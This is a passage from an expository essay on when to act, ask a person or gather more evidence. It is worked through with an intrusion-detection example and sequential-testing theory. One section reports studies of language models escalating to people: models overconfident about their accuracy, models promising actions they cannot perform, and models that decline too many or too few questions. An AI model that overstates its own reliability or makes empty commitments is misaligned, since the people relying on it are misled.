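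The "impostors" were colleagues following their own routines, which is the kind of adversary a world model describes. Someone who had studied the victim's habits would be harder to catch. The test also used even prior odds and counted every error equally. Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa suggest combining the bounds with a cost table to bound expected cost, but they didn't try it.

With the defender's table, the extension would work best as a check. If the pessimistic probability is below 0.056, doing nothing has the lowest expected cost under either estimate. Using the bound as the posterior is riskier, because the table already assigns a higher cost to a missed attack than to a false alarm, and the defender would be adding a second margin of caution. The base rate can change the probability far more than the pessimism does. If 1 in 100 entries came from an impostor instead of 1 in 2, the probabilities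 of 0.43 and 0.52 in the example would fall to 0.008 and 0.011.

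## Calling a person as a third action

Calling an administrator matches neither state because the defender doesn't have to guess whether the address is attacking. The administrator investigates the address, then makes a better-informed choice between doing nothing and blocking. If the administrator always chooses correctly, the only costs in the call row are 5 for the administrator's time and, if the address is attacking, another 10 for damage during the delay.

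After an alert, calling a person saves the defender an average of 13.15 compared with blocking, which is the best action without a call. Researchers in three fields worked out when asking for an answer is worthwhile, under different assumptions about whoever supplies it.

### Rejecting, testing and asking

In 1957 C. K. Chow published a paper on character-recognition machines that could reject a character instead of guessing. A second paper, in 1970, analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejections. The usual version of Chow's rule assigns a cost of 0 to a correct label, 1 to a wrong one, and c to a rejection. For any number of classes, the machine should reject when the highest posterior is at most 1 − c, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with two classes, the machine rejects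 when p is between c and 1 − c. If a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, that range is 0.2 to 0.8.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that c, the cost of rejecting, should be below 0.5, because otherwise guessing costs less. That limit applies to two classes. With ten equally likely digits, a guess is wrong 90 percent of the time, so rejecting could be worthwhile at any cost below 0.9.

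Chow's range is symmetric around one half because both errors cost the same and a rejection costs the same whatever the truth is. The defender's calling range, 0.056 to 0.625, is lower because a missed attack costs more than a wrongly blocked user and a call costs more during an attack.

*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes work by Fumera and colleagues. They found that Chow's rule does poorly when the probability estimates are far off, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class.

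Doctors have a similar choice, since a diagnostic test neither treats a patient nor rules treatment out. Let B be the benefit of treating a sick patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one. Without a test, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above H/(H + B), a threshold that Pauker and Kassirer derived in 1975. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing first. Suppose the test costs T, counting any risk to the patient. Its *sensitivity* is the share of sick patients who test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients who test negative. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, write the two thresholds in a form equivalent to this:

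testing threshold = ((1 − specificity) × H + T) / ((1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B)

test-treatment threshold = (specificity × H − T) / (specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B)

The doctor should withhold treatment below the first threshold and treat without testing above the second. Between them, the doctor should test and follow the result. A costlier or riskier test narrows the testing range from both ends.

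Malaria, for example, has a low treatment threshold because it can kill a young child and treatment is fairly cheap. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that fever alone justifies treating a child where malaria is common and no test is available. A rapid test replaces that single threshold with two.

Doctors have not used the threshold model widely. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) say that the model's thresholds have seemed implausibly far from what doctors do, and they attribute part of the gap to double counting. Sometimes the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. The chance of a clot is then counted twice, once as the probability of disease and again as the harm of leaving it untreated. Their remedy is to assume the patient has the predisposition, then compare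 the risk of the event with the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2 percent of patients and prevents 80 percent of clots, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, the doctor should treat when the risk of a clot is above 2.5 percent.

In software, the program may ask the same person whose wishes are uncertain. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

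Horvitz gives each action one utility if the user wants the service and another if the user doesn't, and the program takes the action with the highest average utility. This gives two thresholds, each of the form F/(F + M) from the two-action rule. For the choice between waiting and asking, F is the annoyance of a needless question and M is what the user gains from a welcome one. For the choice between asking and acting, F is how much worse an unwanted action is than an unwanted question, and M is the bother of confirming something the user wanted anyway. These become the defender's two thresholds when attack replaces the user's goal and blocking replaces the service.

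Horvitz's thresholds depend on the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is more disruptive then. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is worse. Users of LookOut could set the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. The training data is one weak point, since it initially had 500 messages relevant to the calendar and 500 irrelevant ones. In an inbox with a smaller share of relevant messages, the program would ask and act too often unless someone corrected the base rate.

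### An administrator who makes mistakes

A user can usually say whether they want an appointment, but an administrator may misjudge an address. Suppose the administrator misses 10 percent of attacks and wrongly blocks 5 percent of benign addresses. A missed attack costs 100 in place of the 10 for delay, so the two entries in the call row become

- benign: 5 + 0.05 × 30 = 6.5
- attacking: 5 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 24

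The expected cost of a call is now 6.5 + 17.5p, and the calling range shrinks from 0.056–0.625 to 0.079–0.495. The upper end moves much further than the lower one because most of the added cost arises when there is an attack.

This administrator works like a medical test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. Pauker and Kassirer's formulas, with B = 100, H = 30 and T = 5, give a testing range of 0.071 to 0.610. The formulas use the same T for testing sick and healthy patients, so they leave out the damage an attacker does during the investigation.

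| Administrator | Cost if benign | Cost if attacking | Call when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong, with delay | 5 | 15 | 0.056 and 0.625 |
| Sometimes wrong, free and immediate | 1.5 | 10 | 0.016 and 0.740 |
| Sometimes wrong, paid but immediate | 6.5 | 15 | 0.071 and 0.610 |
| Sometimes wrong, paid, with delay | 6.5 | 24 | 0.079 and 0.495 |

After an alert, calling the fallible administrator has an expected cost of 11.69, still well below the 21.11 for blocking. If the rate of wrongly blocked users stays at 5 percent, the administrator would have to miss about 45 percent of attacks before the defender should block without calling.

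The miss rate may depend on which addresses the defender passes on. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews earlier studies, including one in which people got worse at spotting malicious emails as such emails became rarer. In another, Dutt and colleagues trained two groups on simulated alarms, of which 52 percent were real for the first group and 12 percent for the second. When both groups then judged alarms of which 32 percent were real, the first group caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. A defender who calls about every slightly suspicious address may therefore make the administrator less accurate on all of them. The expected-cost formula leaves out this effect if the call row stays fixed.

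### More questions than one person can answer

When calls are scarce, each one uses up a chance to ask about something else. The defender can represent this by adding a charge k to both entries in the original call row, which makes the expected cost of a call 5 + k + 10p. The calling range then runs from (5 + k)/90 to (25 − k)/40. A charge of 5 narrows the range to 0.111–0.5. A charge of about 15.8 eliminates it, because the two ends meet at 0.231, where doing nothing and blocking have the same expected cost. With the fallible administrator, a charge of about 12.5 eliminates the range.

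The right charge for a call is the one at which the defender wants to make exactly as many calls as the administrator can take. Suppose three addresses have attack probabilities of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60. Compared with the best action the defender could take alone, a call saves 13 on the first, 7 on the second and 1 on the third. If the administrator has time for two calls, any charge between 1 and 7 leads the defender to call about the first two addresses. If there is time for only one, the defender should ask about the address at 0.20, even though 0.45 is closer to an even chance. A call is most valuable where acting alone would add the most expected cost, which with these costs is at an attack probability near 0.231.

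Security teams run out of time to investigate alerts, but estimates of their workload vary widely. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, a security vendor with a reason to publicize a high figure. Teams in that survey received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67 percent of them and considered 83 percent false. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organization at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, and notes that no standard benchmark exists. In a study for *SherAgent* (2026), analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a single high-severity alert. At that pace, 100 alerts would take 17 to 33 hours of work and 4,484 would take about 750 to 1,500, though many less severe alerts need less time.

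*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 2,303 security staff in which 51 percent felt that their team was overwhelmed. Analysts respond by learning to ignore whole classes of alerts that ordinary local activity explains. This informally raises the threshold, which is reasonable if the ignored alerts do have low posterior probabilities of attack. The workload also comes in bursts. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) attributes the most serious failures to sudden surges rather than to the usual volume, so a charge for calling an analyst based on an average day would be too low during the surges, when it matters most.

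If the cost of asking a person varies only with the workload, all questions asked at the same workload have the same cost. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several AI agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search old records for it or ask the person. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time, and waiting costs more for urgent tasks.

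Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated from each task separately can always rank the questions correctly. In their example, task A is urgent, but a search of the records has a 75 percent chance of answering it. Task B is less urgent, and a search has only a 10 percent chance of answering it. With just these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while the search for A continues, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for the third task.

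The method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. For example, if the person is available half the time and two tasks can only wait, at costs of 4 and 1 per period, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds 2 to the total cost. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's cost was on average within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible, and it was 18 to 31 percent lower than the cost of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that each agent has the correct probabilities of finding the information.

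In the same model, rare questions aren't necessarily a good sign. An agent with other work to do can sometimes lower the total cost by asking sooner, since the person can answer while the agent works. In one case, the probability that the person had to answer rose from 0.5 to 0.75 when the agent had one more unit of work, even though it followed the best policy both times.

### Learning when to defer

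Chow's rule uses only the machine's confidence. In 2018, Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores how well the person will do. They proposed *learning to defer*, in which a system uses past decisions to learn when a person is more likely to be right than it is. If all errors cost the same and asking a person costs nothing, the best rule is to keep a case when the classifier is more likely to be right than any available person, and otherwise to send it to the person most likely to be right.

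The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose a rejection costs 0.2. Chow's machine rejects a case when its best answer has a probability of 70 percent and keeps one when that probability is 90 percent. If the available expert would be right 60 percent of the time on the first case and 99 percent on the second, a system that learns to defer keeps the first and sends the second to the expert.

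The defender's call row can therefore differ between kinds of address. Suppose the administrator misses 10 percent of familiar attacks but 60 percent of attacks that use a new technique. For an address where any attack would use a new technique, the call row becomes (6.5, 69), and the defender should call only when p is between 0.173 and 0.254. After an alert, the posterior is 0.296, so the defender should block.

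Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that if one expert is better than everyone else at everything, the rule above sends that expert every case. Some earlier systems added a fixed charge for each deferral, but it doesn't adapt when people change shifts or take days off. Alves and colleagues instead train one model to estimate the probability of fraud and another to predict whether a particular analyst will judge a particular case correctly. An optimizer then assigns the cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. The second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed every analyst's decision on every case.

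In tests on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine analysts, the system lowered the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent. The analysts were simulated because few large public datasets record several people's decisions. The result therefore supports the method of assigning cases, but it can't show how predictable real analysts' mistakes are.

Alves and colleagues also advise against training the classifier to specialize in the cases it will decide itself. Such a classifier does worst on the cases meant for a person, which is a problem when nobody is available to take them.

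### Language models that act or escalate

An AI agent that carries out tasks for someone has the defender's problem whenever it could stop and ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied this choice in eight language models. A model first makes a yes-or-no prediction and then either acts on it or escalates, which means handing the decision to a person. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right. If p is now the probability that the prediction is right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of an error), so the model should escalate when

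p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75 percent. This is Chow's rule with c = 1/4, and it assumes that the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior AI agent that can escalate to a senior agent that is right with probability q. If the junior agent has finished its answer and only has to decide whether to submit it, the threshold is q − (cost of asking / cost of an error). With q = 0.9 and the same costs, the threshold falls to 65 percent.

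DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used records of human decisions in four main areas: whether guests kept hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether readers judged Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each prompt described a case and usually included an accuracy signal, such as a statement that 91 percent of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. They drew 250 cases for each condition, or 50 when the model reasoned at length. They then fitted a line to each model's escalation rate at different accuracies and called the accuracy where the line crossed 50 percent the model's implicit threshold.

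The last column below converts each threshold into the cost ratio that would justify it.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost ÷ asking cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

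A threshold above 100 percent means that the fitted line stays above a 50 percent escalation rate even at perfect accuracy. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold. The prompts in this part of the experiment didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is a mistake in itself. But someone who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions would get an agent that acts on far weaker evidence.

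The researchers inferred each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy by removing the signal and looking up which stated accuracy had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 percent). Average self-estimates ranged from 76 to 97 percent, while actual accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80 percent was close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent, but only because large errors canceled out. Its self-estimates in individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

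These beliefs are inferred from behavior. The method assumes that a model escalates at the same rate whether the prompt states its accuracy or the model estimates it. Some of the escalation curves also went up and down as accuracy rose, so one escalation rate could match several accuracies. The 66 percent figure is good evidence that the models' default behavior doesn't track their accuracy, but weaker evidence about what they would output if prompted for an estimate.

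The researchers then tried to move two models to the 75 percent threshold by telling them that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, by letting them reason more, or by doing both. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the rule.

| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0 | 63.9 | 61.9 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 87.1 |

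Qwen3.5-9B improved only when the prompt stated the costs and the model was allowed to reason about them. For GPT-5-mini, each change helped on its own, possibly because the model does some reasoning even at its lowest setting. The columns without stated costs only measure how well a model's default behavior happens to suit a cost ratio that the prompt didn't give.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that copy the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then scored 100 percent in 11 of 12 tests and 98.3 percent in the other. It scored 100 percent on film preferences, which were not in its training examples.

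When the researchers removed the accuracy signal, the score fell to about 84 percent. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 percent. Even 84 percent overstates how well the model did. The test used cost ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50, and a guess of 80 percent leads to acting at the first two and escalating at the rest, whatever the case. At a ratio of 4, where the details of the case matter most, the score was between 48 and 68 percent.

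The fine-tuning experiment therefore tests whether a model can apply the expected-cost rule to a probability it is given. The model didn't learn to recognize when it is likely to be wrong, which is a separate skill. Asking a person is also simpler in this setup than it is for the defender. The person never errs, because the recorded human decision counts as the truth. Every question has the same cost, and there is no limit on questions. Both kinds of error also have the same cost, whereas the defender's thresholds depend heavily on the difference in cost between a missed attack and a false alarm.

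### Newer models

Newer models solve harder problems, but that doesn't reliably make them better at deciding when not to answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 15,000 questions. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −L, where L varies with the question, and refusing an answerable question scores −2. The best rule for an answerable question is to answer when the probability of being right is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L), which is 73 percent when L is 10 and 94 percent when L is 50.

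GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75 percent of the answerable questions, and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62 percent. But GPT-5.6 Sol declined only 62 percent of the questions that had a false premise or too little information, while Gemini declined 92 percent. Gemini also had the higher overall score, 0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extended reasoning raised four models' accuracy on answerable questions but made all four decline fewer of the others. The overall score rose clearly for one model, fell clearly for another and barely changed for the other two. Half of the questions should be declined, probably a far larger share than in ordinary use, so the benchmark favors cautious models. Language models also judged how serious each error would be, and people checked a sample.

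*Empty Commitments* (2026) offers some evidence that frontier models ask more readily. It tested whether models promise things they can't deliver, such as a reminder when they have no way to send one. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 percent of its responses, compared with 45.9 percent for a group of open models, and it usually said that it couldn't do the task. When it had a scheduling tool, it often asked before acting. However, GPT-6.1 Sol graded its own replies, and the figures don't measure whether its questions were worth the user's time.

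Stating the threshold in the prompt barely changes how often small models abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of open models to answer only if their probability of being correct was above a stated level. When the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, raising the level from 50 to 90 percent lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Adding the line that offered that reply had a much larger effect, raising abstention from 20 to 91 percent at a threshold of 75 percent. The models still hardly adjusted to the threshold when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was correct, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Larger models do somewhat better. In an earlier study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 75 and 90 percent each would have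 scored higher by never answering.

Training can teach the comparison, as it did for Qwen3.5-9B. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for the probability of an event, then gave them the costs of two errors and asked for a decision. The models often chose an action that contradicted the probability they had just stated. They did so less often after fine-tuning on examples that combined each model's own probability with the correct cost calculation, even on subjects and wordings absent from their training.

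Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text in some prompts. No action is justified in these cases, and the right response is to name the missing cost. Models trained to detect missing costs became worse at choosing an action when both costs were present, so the researchers used one model to check for missing costs and another to decide. This gave the best overall accuracy for five of the six models. An agent may therefore need to ask about a cost as well as about the state, and often only the person who delegated the task can supply the cost.

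## Acting now or observing again

Besides calling an administrator for a judgment, the defender can gather more evidence by watching the address for another minute to see whether the detector raises an alert. Suppose that watching costs 20 if the address is attacking, because the attack continues in the meantime, and nothing if it is benign. The address doesn't change state while the defender watches. In each minute, the detector raises an alert with probability 0.8 if the address is attacking and 0.1 if it is benign, regardless of whether it raised alerts in earlier minutes.

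### What one more look is worth

At the base rate of 0.05, the best immediate action is to do nothing, at an expected cost of 5. If watching for an extra minute added no cost, the defender would call on an alert and otherwise do nothing, at an expected cost of 2.075. Watching would therefore reduce the expected cost by 5 − 2.075 = 2.925. Waiting adds an expected cost of 20 × 0.05 = 1, which brings the total to 3.075. This is less than 5, so the defender should watch.

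The same calculation at other probabilities gives:

| Probability of attack | Cost of acting now | Cost after a free look | Value of the look | Price of the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 5.00 | 2.08 | 2.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 8.00 | 6.15 | 1.85 | 6.00 |
| 0.625 | 11.25 | 4.69 | 6.56 | 12.50 |
| 0.95 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 19.00 |

Of these five probabilities, a look is worth most at 0.625, but an attack is then so likely that a minute's delay costs about twice as much as the look is worth. If p is the probability of an attack, watching and then calling only on an alert has an expected cost of 0.5 + 51.5p. This is lower than the cost of doing nothing, 100p, when p is above 0.010, and lower than the cost of calling at once, 5 + 10p, when p is below 0.108. With one look allowed, the defender should watch when p is between 0.010 and 0.108.

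A look can have value even though it leaves the posterior unchanged on average. An alert has probability 0.135 and moves the posterior to 0.296, and silence has probability 0.865 and moves it to 0.012. The weighted average of these two posteriors is exactly 0.05, the posterior before the look. The cost of the best action can still fall on average, because the lower envelope bends downward at each threshold. Its average height at two posteriors on either side of a bend is therefore less than its height at their average. A look that can't change the action has no value, as at 0.005 and 0.95. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* compares the value of looking to that of a stock option, which has value even if the expected future price of the stock equals today's price.

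### Several looks

A defender who may look more than once has to know what the later looks are worth before judging the first. *Backward induction* does this by starting from the end. Let V₀(p) be the cost of the best immediate action, and let Vₙ(p) be the lowest expected cost when the defender may still take up to n looks. Then

Vₙ(p) = min{ V₀(p), 20p + P(alert) × Vₙ₋₁(p after an alert) + P(no alert) × Vₙ₋₁(p after no alert) }

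The defender calculates V₁ from V₀, V₂ from V₁, and so on. For the running example, this gives:

| Looks allowed | Watch when p is between | Expected cost at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.010 and 0.108 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 0.0027 and 0.129 | 3.02 |
| 3 | 0.0027 and 0.129 | 2.93 |
| 4 | 0.0025 and 0.131 | 2.90 |
| No limit | 0.0025 and 0.131 | 2.89 |

Most of the saving comes from the first look, but allowing a second lowers the bottom of the range to about a quarter of its value. At p = 0.005, one alert raises the probability to only 0.039, which is too low to justify a call, so a single look is useless. With two looks, the defender can check that alert, and a second alert raises the probability to 0.24, which justifies a call. A defender who plans only one look ahead would therefore stop too early.

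With no limit on the number of observations, the defender does nothing when the probability is below 0.0025, watches up to 0.131, calls up to 0.625 and blocks above that. Starting at 0.05, the defender calls if the first minute brings an alert. A quiet minute followed by an alert leaves the probability at 0.086, so the defender keeps watching. Three quiet minutes bring it down to 0.0006, and the defender stops watching and does nothing.

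The reason for stopping does not affect the final choice. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) shows that the stopping rule contributes only a factor that is the same for every state, which cancels in Bayes' theorem. The best action at a posterior of 0.3 is the same whether the defender planned to stop there or ran out of time.

### Why there are two boundaries

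A plan for watching specifies what to do after every possible series of alerts and quiet minutes. A plan's expected cost is linear in p, since it is (1 − p) times the plan's cost for a benign address plus p times its cost for an attacking one. The earlier argument about the action with the lowest expected cost therefore also applies to plans.

The probabilities of attack at which blocking at once has the lowest expected cost form a convex set, so if blocking is best at two probabilities, it is best at every probability between them. Blocking is also best when an attack is certain, so its region runs from some boundary up to 1. By the same argument, the region for doing nothing runs from 0 up to some boundary. If these are the only two final actions, the defender watches exactly when the probability lies between the two boundaries.

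The argument holds for any number of final actions, but with three or more the watching region can split into separate ranges. If a minute of watching cost 5 during an attack instead of 20, a defender with one look would watch between 0.008 and 0.170, call between 0.170 and 0.263, and watch again between 0.263 and 0.738. The look helps the defender choose between doing nothing and calling in the lower range, and between calling and blocking in the upper range. At 0.2, the look is unlikely to change the decision by enough to justify its cost.

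Blackwell and colleagues studied this general problem in 1949, assuming a known prior and costs for wrong actions and for sampling. They first found the best procedure for a limited number of observations, then the best one without a limit, under very general assumptions about the observations and their cost. They gave more detailed results for a finite list of actions, random sampling and a cost that depends only on the number of observations. Their explicit solutions cover the narrower case of two actions and a constant cost per observation.

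### Wald's test

Wald had reached the two-boundary rule in a different way. During the Second World War, Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis worked in a statistical research group at Columbia University, where the Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* that their problem led Wald to develop sequential analysis, in which the data determine when an experiment ends.

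Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* decides between two hypotheses, such as benign and attacking. It tracks a likelihood ratio, L, which starts at 1. With the defender's detector, each alert multiplies L by 8 and each quiet minute multiplies it by 2/9. The test continues while L is between two fixed numbers, A below 1 and B above 1. It accepts "attacking" when L reaches B and "benign" when L falls to A. The posterior odds are the prior odds times L, so fixed boundaries for L correspond to fixed boundaries for the posterior.

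The boundaries limit the probability of each error. Any series of observations that ends at or above B is at least B times as likely to come from an attacker as from a benign address. The probabilities of all such series for an attacker sum to at most 1, so a benign address reaches B with probability at most 1/B. By the same reasoning, an attacker falls to A with probability at most A.

The saving can be calculated from an exercise in MIT's *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003). Each observation favors one of the hypotheses by a factor of 2, and favors the true one two thirds of the time. A test of fixed size needs 23 observations to keep both error rates below 5 percent, and its error rate is then 4.8 percent. A sequential test can stop as soon as one hypothesis leads by five observations, so B = 32 and A = 1/32. Its error rate is 1/33, or 3.0 percent, and it takes 14.1 observations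 on average. However, it can take more than 23 observations, and there is no upper limit on its length.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any rival test whose two error probabilities are both no higher than those of Wald's test needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The MIT notes call this property "unexpectedly strong", because one might have expected a rival to save observations under one hypothesis by using more under the other. Because the property holds under each hypothesis separately, the result doesn't require an observation to cost the same under both.

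The theorem's statement involves neither priors nor costs, but its proof uses both. MIT's *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003) proves it the same way, by treating the test as the rule with the lowest expected cost for some prior, some losses and some cost per observation. Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, found gaps in the original argument. Wald and Wolfowitz needed to know that their rule would eventually stop to show that it had the lowest expected cost, but the obvious proof that it stops assumed that it had the lowest expected cost. Skibinsky repaired the proof, and the theorem still holds. In *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1950), Wald and Wolfowitz extended the convexity argument behind the theorem to problems with any number of possible decisions, including infinitely many.

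The 1948 theorem requires exactly two fully specified hypotheses, and under each of them the observations must be independent and follow the same distribution. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, review what happens without these conditions. If the observations depend on one another, the test can still be close to the best, but only as the permitted error rates approach zero. With three or more hypotheses, the best test is very hard to find, but Gary Lorden showed in 1977 that a combination of Wald's tests comes so close to it that the difference in average sample size vanishes as the error rates shrink.

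A minute of network traffic resembles the minute before it, so alerts from one detector are rarely independent. If a harmless backup job sets off the detector, it will probably do so again a minute later. Multiplying the odds by 8 for each alert would then make the defender much too confident.

### Detectors that consult one another

Another way to observe again is to consult a different detector. *A Distributed Sequential Algorithm for Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks* (Zhu, Fung and colleagues, 2010) applies the two-boundary rule to a network of detectors belonging to different organizations. When a detector cannot classify an alert confidently, it requests diagnoses from its peers one at a time and updates its probability of an intrusion after each answer. Each answer has a cost, as do a missed attack and a false alarm. The detector raises an alarm if the probability reaches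 the upper boundary, reports no intrusion if it falls to the lower one, and consults another peer if it is in between. If no peers remain, the detector has to decide using the answers it has already received.

The detector must also estimate how reliable each peer is. It sends out test cases it already has the answers to, counts each peer's hits and false alarms, and gives recent results more weight.

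Finding the exact boundaries takes backward induction, which Zhu and colleagues avoid with an approximation that goes back to Wald. They choose a target detection rate and a target false-alarm rate. They then set B to the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and A to the miss rate divided by the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm. With targets of 95 and 10 percent, B is 9.5 and A is 0.056. These formulas are convenient, but they include neither the costs nor the base rate. The detector therefore raises an alarm at a likelihood ratio of 9.5 whether the base rate is 5 percent, which gives a posterior of 0.33, or one attacking address in 10,000, which gives a posterior of 0.001.

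In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, a detector with these targets had to consult about 50 peers with an expertise of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 3 with an expertise of 0.7. Peers with low expertise often contradict one another, so the evidence moves back and forth between the boundaries. Zhu and colleagues report that their theoretical estimate matches these counts, but they can't have used the simplified formula in the paper, because it never gives a positive number of peers. The paper's decision step also reverses the inequalities for the likelihood ratio, so anyone implementing the method should use the boundaries for the probability instead.

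Zhu and colleagues also compared ways of combining the answers of ten detectors. Combining them by Bayes' theorem gave a lower expected cost than averaging them at every setting tried, and the advantage grew as the cost assigned to missed attacks rose. This is expected, because the averaging methods kept a cutoff of 0.5 whatever the costs were. The simulated peers made their errors independently, as Ulvila and Gaffney assumed for their two detectors. Zhu and colleagues left correlated answers, and dishonest peers who collude, to future work.

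### An attack that hasn't started yet

So far the address has been benign or attacking from the start. A defender who monitors a customer's machine for months faces a different problem, because the machine is benign at first and an intruder may take it over at an unknown time. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a standard version of this problem in the early 1960s. In each period an attack that hasn't begun starts with a fixed probability ρ. The defender chooses when to raise an alarm, and wants to minimize

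F × P(alarm before the attack starts) + D × (expected delay after it starts)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and D is the cost of each period of delay.

The posterior p is now the probability that the attack has already begun. Before each new observation it rises to p + (1 − p)ρ, since the attack may have started in the meantime, and Bayes' theorem then updates it as usual. Suppose ρ is 1 percent per minute. With the defender's detector, p levels off at about 0.003 during a long spell without alerts. One alert then raises it to 0.094, and a second in the next minute raises it to 0.48.

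The best rule is to raise the alarm as soon as p reaches a single threshold. The alarm region still runs from some boundary up to 1, by the earlier argument about straight lines. There is no lower boundary at which the defender should stop watching, because a machine that is benign today may come under attack tomorrow.

Suppose that the only response is to block, that blocking too early costs 30, and that each minute of delay costs 20. If the defender looks only one minute ahead, the only benefit of waiting is that the attack might start in that minute, which would make the block correct. The expected benefit is 30 × 0.01 × (1 − p) and the expected cost of delay is 20p, which gives a threshold of 0.015. Backward induction also counts what the defender would learn by waiting, and gives a threshold of about 0.084. After a quiet spell, the defender should therefore block at the first alert,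 even though about nine in ten such blocks will be mistaken. The expected cost is 27.7, only slightly below the 30 for blocking at the outset. The saving is small because the detector raises a false alert in 10 percent of harmless minutes, while attacks start in only 1 percent. This makes it too noisy for continuous monitoring when the only possible response has a high cost.

A constant ρ is convenient but may be unrealistic, because attackers choose when to strike. Lorden's theory needs no prior for the starting time and instead guards against the worst case. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) treats intrusion prevention as a stopping problem in which the intrusion starts at a random time and the defender can stop several times, taking a defensive action at each stop.

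### A language model that hands over partway

Stopping rules also apply to a program that monitors its own work. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a small language model can hand a task to a larger one before finishing its own answer. The unknown state is whether the finished answer would be correct. Each step of the small model's output provides a signal, such as how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next words, that updates the probability p that the answer would be correct.

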